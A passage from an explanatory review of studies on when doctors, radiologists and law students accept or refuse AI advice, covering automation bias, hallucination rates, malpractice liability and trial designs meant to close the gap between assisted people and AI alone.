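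The figures are uncertain because they rest on 23 decisions with apparent support and 25 without, and the 95% intervals run from 17% to 53% and from 79% to 100%. Physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Their instructions were to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer, but someone already half persuaded may read a passage more generously. In that case, belief in the answer would be partly a cause of the rating, and not only a result of the apparent support.

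### The case for scepticism

So far, refusing the AI has mostly looked like a mistake, because CORA was much better than the physicians. The best evidence on the danger of accepting wrong advice comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

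The physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original advice and 73.3% with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the altered advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

Only three of the six vignettes contained errors, so the effect on those three must have been larger than the average across all six. If the other three were unaffected, a planted error lowered the chance of a correct top diagnosis by roughly 29 to 37 points, and physicians would still have got more than half of those cases right. Some may never have seen the errors, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Accuracy presumably fell further among those who did read the bad advice than the average suggests.

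The trial shows that bad advice can mislead doctors even after 20 hours of training, but not that doctors should generally trust AI less. It had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than none. Half is also a very high error rate. If one answer in eight were wrong, as with CORA, and each error lowered a score by 29 to 37 points, the average would fall by about 4 points. In the dermatology study, physicians corrected 110 of 736 answers after seeing CORA's advice, which is equivalent to 15 points. The two studies are too different to compare properly, but at CORA's error rate, blanket distrust would probably do more harm than good.

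Trust in an AI can be reasonable at first and later lead to mistakes, as a mammogram study shows. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

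In those 40 cases the supposed AI was right 70% of the time, while the radiologists were right about 80% of the time without bad advice, so refusing it whenever they felt fairly confident would have been a good policy. But a radiologist who had just seen ten good suggestions in a row had reason to trust the eleventh. By the same test, then, some of the people who followed bad advice were being reasonable, as were some who refused good advice. Following bad advice became harder to justify as the session went on, because 12 wrong suggestions should give an expert some reason to doubt the system. Very experienced readers resisted bad advice more often, which suggests that many of the mistakes were visible to someone who knew what to look for.

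### Do people adjust to the errors they see?

To refuse an AI at the right rate, people have to learn from its mistakes. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this, using 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

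The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth $0.45 per attempt (0.9 × $0.50), and one that succeeds half the time is worth $0.25. The bids therefore fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20. Participants bid close to what the worse tool was worth but greatly undervalued the better one.

Some of the low bidding has reasonable explanations. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own ability, and people often bid low on gambles. But these reasons apply to all three groups, so they explain the low bids better than the small differences between the groups.

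Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more than errors on complicated ones, but the average bids, $0.23 and $0.25, did not differ significantly. If professionals behave the same way, an AI's mistakes may leave them with a vague sense that it is unreliable, when it would be more useful to remember what kind of question it got wrong. However, the participants were members of the public using a drawing tool, and a doctor who catches a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose may well learn a more specific lesson.

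### Models differ in how often they guess

An answer should also count for more if the AI would have admitted not knowing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

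The rate varies widely among current models. In October 2026, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, the firm measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

These are not overall error rates, so 59% doesn't mean that most of a model's answers are wrong. A model that declined every question would score 0%. On one version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for medical advice.

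The rate becomes useful when one combines it with accuracy. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on a share *h* of the rest, the chance that an answer it gives is right is

a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × h)

Two hypothetical models each answer 60% of questions correctly. They differ in their hallucination rate, which is how often they give a wrong answer to the remaining questions instead of declining to answer. The first model's rate is 59%, so 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second's is 4%, so 97% of the answers it gives are right. A specialist who is 85% sure of an answer should usually keep it when the first model disagrees and change it when the second does, even though both models answer the same share of questions correctly.

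A doctor can't apply these numbers directly to patients, because trivia-like questions across 42 topics are a poor stand-in for diagnosis. They do show that "AI makes things up" is too crude a reason to refuse it. That reason also goes out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, so a doctor who distrusts AI because of an older model may be refusing a quite different one.

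### Reasons that an answer key leaves out

Professionals may have good reasons to refuse the AI's advice that would never show up in a vignette study. The most obvious is that they know something the AI doesn't. The AI may be working from an outdated medication list, or from notes that record a suspected diagnosis as confirmed. Barone and colleagues, who review the use of LLMs in surgery, also point out that a recommendation based on the preoperative record can become wrong when the patient's condition changes. In such cases the AI can reason perfectly from the record and still be wrong about the patient. The evidence on judges suggests some caution, since most of those who used information outside the record used it badly. A doctor who can name the missing fact has a much stronger case than one who just feels that the patient is different. Better still, the doctor can give the AI that fact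 and see whether its answer changes.

A doctor can also reasonably accept an AI's facts but reject its plan because of the patient's wishes. Barone and colleagues describe a hypothetical frail patient with kidney disease and a newly diagnosed cancer of the digestive tract. An AI might correctly estimate a high risk of complications from surgery. Surgery may still be the right choice, because the outlook without it may be worse and the patient may think the risk worth taking. Barone and colleagues therefore distinguish relying on an AI appropriately from making a good decision for the particular patient.

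Doctors might also refuse help to keep their own skills. Medical Economics, reporting on an essay in JAMA, notes that doctors' proficiency may erode as they rely on AI, and that researchers have already documented this among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. This is a good reason for doctors to work through some cases by themselves first, but it doesn't justify ignoring a correct answer already on the screen, because the patient bears the consequences.

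### Liability mostly pushes the other way

Recent experiments suggest that fear of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to accept AI advice, even though they have to answer for the decision. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues presented mock jurors with two malpractice cases against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed on a scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage; in the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

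When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had also found nothing wrong. Radiologists therefore take a legal risk as well as a medical one when they overrule a warning, and they have some legal protection when the AI makes the same mistake they do.

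Like the researchers who count missed corrections, the jurors judged with hindsight. They knew that the patient had a bleed or a tumour, so they knew that the AI had been right this time. Fewer of them ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong. They needed that error rate to judge whether the refusal was reasonable. If an AI raises ten false alarms for every real one, a radiologist who overrules it has usually done the right thing.

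Both cases involved a missed disease, the situation in which the law is most likely to favour following the AI. Nobody sues because a radiologist correctly ignored a false alarm, though patients may well sue over an unnecessary operation that an AI recommended. Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering extra scans, which cost money and frighten patients. The test of weighing harms supports an extra scan when the chance of finding a tumour makes it worthwhile for the patient, but not when its only benefit is to protect the doctor in court.

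Doctors have little power to change this by themselves. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations to be responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular AI product. Such laws would make it safer to follow an AI, but they could make refusing look riskier by comparison unless they also protected doctors who had good reasons to disagree with it.

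### What one needs to know before calling a refusal under-reliance

Researchers can use three answers and an answer key to count missed corrections. To call those refusals under-reliance, they also need to know what each person could reasonably have believed and what was at stake. The right-hand column of this checklist shows how much of that information is available from the dermatology study, which is among the most complete studies of professionals so far.

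| What to record | Why it matters | In the dermatology study |
|---|---|---|
| The person's first answer, the AI's answer as shown on the screen, and the final answer | Shows whether the person refused anything | Yes |
| The right answer, from a source independent of both | Shows whether the refusal was a mistake | Yes |
| How sure the person was before seeing the advice | Separates knowledge from guesses | No |
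| How often the AI is right when it disagrees with such people | Shows which side was likelier to be right | Yes, by calculation: 171 of 219 disputes |
| What the person had been told or had seen of the AI's record | Shows whether they could have known this | Physicians got no accuracy figures and no feedback |
| Facts that only the person or only the AI had | May justify a refusal, or undermine it | Both had the same written question, but CORA could also search guidelines and a textbook |
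| What the person could have looked up in the time available | Shows whether a false belief was excusable | The cited passages only; the study told physicians not to use other sources |
| The harm from each kind of mistake | May justify refusing an answer that is probably right | None, because these were exam questions |
| The person's reason for refusing | Separates a considered refusal from a careless one | Only ratings of the citations |

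## Trials that change one step at a time

Counting refusals shows how many good answers people turned down, but not what would have made them accept more. The chat logs of the 2023 diagnostic trial have the same weakness. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, that trial tested none of the explanations proposed for its result, such as poor prompting, anchoring and the dismissal of conflicting advice. To test one of them, researchers have to change the step where the problem is thought to occur. For example, if doctors score closer to the AI working alone when they get help writing their prompts, poor prompting was part of the problem.

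Ideally, such a trial would have two assisted groups, one with the change and one without, and would also score the AI alone. The share of the gap that the change closes is then

(score with the change − ordinary assisted score) ÷ (AI's score − ordinary assisted score)

If ordinary assisted doctors score 76%, the AI 92% and doctors with the change 84%, the change has closed half the gap.

Improving one step may change the results only slightly even if that step causes many of the failures, because a right answer has to get through every step. Suppose doctors' questions draw out the AI's right answer half the time, and doctors who see it accept it one time in five. Then 10% of the possible corrections reach the final decision. Perfect questions would raise that only to 20% unless doctors also accepted the right answer more often, even though bad questions had been blocking it half the time.

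### Training doctors to use the AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues found the largest gain from an LLM in any of these trials when they tested doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on AI (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). The course lasted 20 hours, according to LUMS, Qazi's university. The trial's registry entry lists its content as using ChatGPT-4o, writing prompts and evaluating the output (Akhtar, 2025, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*). A random half of the doctors could then use GPT-4o in addition to their usual resources, and everyone had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

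The 58 doctors who finished averaged 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points higher than the doctors using it (5.5 to 17.5). Assistance therefore closed about 70% of the gap between unassisted doctors and the AI, compared with 2 of 18 points in the 2023 trial.

Both groups had the training, so the trial measured what GPT-4o adds for trained doctors and can't show what the training added. Comparing the results with the 2023 trial doesn't isolate the effect of training either, because these doctors had a newer model and much more room to improve, since unassisted doctors in the 2023 trial scored 74%. Even a comparison with untrained doctors wouldn't show whether the training improved how doctors question the model or how they judge its answers, because the course taught both. *Automation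 Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a later trial with planted errors, suggests that 20 hours of training leaves plenty of room for bad judgement.

Doctors ignoring good advice can explain only part of the remaining 11.5 points. LUMS reports that doctors outscored GPT-4o in 31% of cases, which Qazi attributes to warning signs and contextual details that the AI missed. Some of these higher scores must be due to chance, since scores vary from case to case.

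### A system that reads the record itself

A more drastic remedy for bad questions is to send the AI the doctor's notes automatically, so that the doctor doesn't have to write a question. Clinicians at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic network, had to press a button to consult the AI until January 2025, when a new version of the tool replaced the button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, AI Consult, which sends the notes so far to GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open. A red warning, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic, appears in a window that the clinician must acknowledge before going on, but the clinician can still leave the decision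 unchanged.

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran in "shadow mode", producing and storing the same warnings without showing them.

Korom and colleagues call a visit "left in red" if the last assessment of any part of it was still red. This measure separates whether clinicians heed the AI's warnings from how well they consult it, because they didn't have to remember to use the AI, choose which facts to send or word a question. Shadow mode shows how many warnings remain when nobody sees them, which is a useful comparison because some disappear anyway as the clinician completes the notes.

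At first, showing clinicians the warnings made almost no difference, and 35% to 40% of visits ended in red in both groups. By the end of the study, the rate had fallen to 20% for clinicians with the tool but was still 40% in shadow mode.

Part of that fall came from clinicians making fewer mistakes. Among those with the tool, the share of visits that started red dropped from 45% to 35%. They also resolved more warnings. Comparing the two rates suggests that the share of red visits that cleared rose from about a sixth at the beginning to over two fifths at the end. The initial share was no higher than in shadow mode. These estimates are rough because a visit that starts well can turn red later.

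The early weeks are good evidence that removing the need to ask isn't enough, but they don't show that clinicians were stubborn. Some may not have read the warnings, and others wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The warnings were informative: independent physicians found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis, against 21% of those left in green. But they found no such error in more than half of the red visits, so some disagreement with the warnings was reasonable.

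Penda changed many things at once, so it is unclear what made clinicians heed more of the warnings. It sped up the software, which had become slow under heavy use, and adjusted the thresholds for warnings. Colleagues coached clinicians and urged them to write notes during the visit. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers. Clinicians who know that Penda is counting their red warnings have a reason to clear them, and they can sometimes do so by editing the notes without changing the treatment.

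The reviewers' ratings suggest that decisions improved too. After the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reductions in the first month were 6% and 4%, both compatible with no effect. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so it is uncertain whether the reductions grew. The published figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about half of the later visits with the tool, compared with about 57% of those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

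### Did patients get better?

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested how AI Consult affected patients' health. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide most primary care in Kenya. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

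An odds ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the raw percentages slightly favour the other group. This is probably because the two groups were spread differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the other group's. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

For the trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4%.

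These totals show that outright refusal was not the main problem. The experts found 716 choices unjustified. Refusals and cases of full compliance together numbered only 427, so in at least 289 of the unjustified choices, the clinician followed the advice partly. For example, a clinician might drop an unnecessary antibiotic but not order the test that the AI recommended. Most laboratory studies can't detect this kind of loss, because their participants either switch to the AI's answer or don't.

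The main result might not have changed much even if clinicians had heeded the tool more often. Only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure, and the trial was sized to detect a larger effect than the one it found. But reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as appropriate more often when the clinician had the tool, with odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71. Neither Kenyan study measured the AI alone, so nobody knows how far the tool closed the gap between clinicians' decisions and GPT-4o's own.

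Clinicians elsewhere have responded more readily to unrequested advice. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan, received feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. They changed what they prescribed for more than half of the patients, though the changes weren't necessarily improvements.

### An AI that listens to the consultation

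Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, also removed the need for doctors to ask the AI for help, and did score the AI alone. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 of these consultations, chosen at random, a system built on GPT-4o listened to the conversation and displayed a running list of possible diagnoses.

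Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the system and 62.3% without it, an adjusted difference of 12.3 points (2.7 to 22.6). The assisted doctors did not differ significantly from the AI alone, but that comparison is too imprecise to show that they closed the gap (odds ratio 1.24, interval 0.45 to 3.44). There may have been little gap to close, since the AI did not significantly outperform the unassisted doctors either. The AI also had only the information that came from the doctor's questions to the patient, so its score depended partly on the doctor's skill.

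In the published counts, the AI's main suggestion was right in 89 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor put the same diagnosis first in 73 of those (82%). In the unassisted consultations, where the system's suggestions were hidden from the doctor, the doctor put the same diagnosis first in 47 of the 73 cases where the main suggestion was right (64%). Seeing the suggestion therefore seems to have helped doctors get some diagnoses right that they would have missed, but they still put something else first in almost a fifth of the cases where the right answer was on the screen. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors matched it 57% of the time if they saw it and 40% if they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the system.

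### Better explanations

In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, assisted participants received prepared suggestions, so badly worded questions to the AI can't explain why they still scored about 20 points below GPT-5. The benefit didn't differ detectably between participants who used LLMs daily and those who never did, which is slight evidence against the idea that people only need more practice. But the trial was too small to settle this, and because everyone saw suggestions in the same form, it can't show whether a different form would have persuaded more participants.

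In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the explanations that came with AI answers. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw answers that GPT-4 had written in advance, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

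Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group (5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2), and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The three formats came from three different prompts, so both the AI's answers and its explanations differed. GPT-4 alone was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. That is a difference of one case out of 20. But a radiologist who copied every answer would gain 5 points from it, which is most of the 7.2-point advantage.

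The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead. When they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, accuracy was highest with the list, at 95.8%, compared with 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. This second check excludes cases where the format might have mattered most, so it doesn't prove that explanations are useless.

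The reasoning also didn't help radiologists reject bad advice. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, about the same as with little or no explanation (25% to 31%). So any advantage the format had must have come mainly from good advice, because either the AI gave more of it or radiologists accepted more of it. Radiologists did worst with the ranked list, following its top suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong, even though the right diagnosis was sometimes further down.

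### Showing two answers or sharing out the question

A system can also show people two answers and let them choose, or give them only the parts of a question that are difficult for the AI. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried both methods with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 members of the public in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The tasks ranged from answering graduate-level science questions to spotting deception in conversations.

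They tested both methods on questions where the AI was least confident. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. This put people roughly level with the AI, since their 0.6-point lead amounts to less than one of the 122 questions.

The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The AI was right on only 37.7% of the questions, but those questions contributed about two thirds of the overall improvement. People mostly improved by adopting the AI's right answers rather than by catching its wrong ones. They also tended to favour the first answer shown, even when the second was right, so offering an alternative did not remove the anchoring effect.

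In the second method, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person and combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that needed a web search and by 25 points on questions about long texts. But the system sent people only 0.5% of the smaller questions about long texts, so the AI probably produced most of the 25-point gain by itself.

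Accuracy fell by 41.7 points on difficult science questions and didn't change on deception tasks, in which people had to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation. Splitting up the work only helps if whoever splits it understands what the question is for. When a conversation in the deception tasks was about gardening, GPT-5-mini produced smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the deception.

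### Checking debt cases against the file

The best result for people working with an AI comes from law. When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, a US court can issue a default judgment, which decides the case for the creditor without a trial. Staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that reads the file, which averages about 55 pages, and recommends whether to mark each requirement as satisfied. It supports each recommendation with quotes from the file, which the reviewer can open on the original page.

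The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student checked 12 real cases for seven requirements. Average accuracy across the seven requirements was 93.7% with the assistant, 88.4% without it and 92.7% for the assistant alone. Assisted students were about a quarter faster than unassisted students. They scored higher than both the assistant and the unassisted students on six of the seven requirements, although their lead over the assistant was 1 to 3 points and not statistically significant.

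These accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because most files had no defect. Going by the published counts, someone who ticked "satisfied" every time would have averaged 93.8%, slightly more than the assisted students, while missing every bad case. The share of defects people found is more informative. Of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, assisted students rejected 94% and unassisted students 61%. Of 11 cases with flaws that should have blocked the judgment entirely, assisted students rejected 82% and unassisted students 73%. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the assistant did more than discourage false alarms.

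The design probably helped because checking was much easier than searching. A student could confirm the date of the last payment in a highlighted sentence within seconds, when finding it might have taken minutes. The quotes also came from the case file, where a sentence giving the payment date is strong evidence that the answer is right. The guideline passages in the dermatology study were weaker evidence, because an accurate passage could still make a wrong answer look well supported. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the assistant also removed the need to write queries and no group used it without the quotes.

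### Giving the doctor and the AI different jobs

If people lose so much when they judge an AI's answer, one solution is to have them do it less often. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this in *Radiology* in 2025. They describe three ways to divide the work. The AI can begin, for instance by assembling the patient's history, and then hand over to the doctor. The doctor can begin and leave later work, such as drafting the report, to the AI. Or each case can go to either the doctor or the AI, with the AI handling scans that are clearly normal.

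The calculation by Agarwal and colleagues supports the third arrangement, because the best division of cases for their radiologists rarely involved showing a person the AI's prediction. But allocating cases requires knowing which ones the AI will get wrong. Xu and colleagues tried to predict this from the AI's stated confidence. The AI alone scored 68.9% across their questions, and people were right on another 8.9% that it got wrong, so perfect allocation would have reached 77.8%. The best rule they found reached 69.3%. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence couldn't be used to identify the questions that needed a person. Specialists might have done better than these members of the public, but the allocation problem would remain.

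Splitting a single case into stages has a different weakness. If an AI summarises the history of the man with leg pain and failing kidneys and leaves out the procedure on his coronary artery, the doctor who takes over has no reason to think of cholesterol embolism. This reverses the short-query problem, because the AI now decides which facts the doctor sees.

Separating the roles also removes a second check on the AI's work. The law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes because they were reviewing the same requirements. That check is worth keeping if people correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. In the nephrology trial they plainly didn't, and in the court study they may have. A fair test of the proposal would randomise cases between separate roles and ordinary assistance, and count the errors nobody was in a position to notice.

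### Which explanations gain support

| Study | What changed | Unassisted | Assisted | AI alone | Main obstacle to crediting one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Access to GPT-4o after training | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% | Everyone had the training |
| Korom and colleagues | Automatic warnings, then coaching | – | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Not measured | Many changes at once |
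| Agweyu and colleagues | Automatic warnings | 2.0% treatment failure | 2.2% treatment failure | Not measured | Outcome too rare |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | AI listens and suggests | 62.3% | 74.6% | No significant difference from assisted | AI depended on the doctor's questions |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Same prepared answer for everyone | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | Judging and deciding not separated |
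| Spitzer and colleagues | Form of the explanation | – | 12.2 points above unassisted with step-by-step reasoning | 80% with step-by-step reasoning | AI's answers changed too |
| Xu and colleagues | Two answers shown | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% | Lay participants, hard questions only |
| Worledge and colleagues | AI searches and quotes, person checks | 88.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% | No group without quotes |

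These trials most strongly support the idea that people fail to use good answers they have seen. In both the nephrology trial and the Kenyan study, users received advice without having to ask for it, and much of the good advice still went unused. In the Kenyan study this changed within weeks, so it isn't simply a fixed trait of clinicians.

It is still unclear whether bad questions explain why doctors using AI score below the AI alone. The chat logs contained no evidence of a link between input type and score. But in the study by Everett and colleagues, a facilitator showed doctors how to paste in the full case, and those doctors scored close to the AI. None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to better or worse ways of asking while keeping everything else the same.

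The trials in which people caught up with the AI had a common design, but the AI's lead over unassisted people was also small, and a small lead is much easier to close. It was about 4 points in the court study and 9 points on Xu's difficult questions, compared with about 40 in both the Pakistan and nephrology trials. Researchers need to test quotes and paired answers where the AI is far ahead before crediting them with solving the problem.
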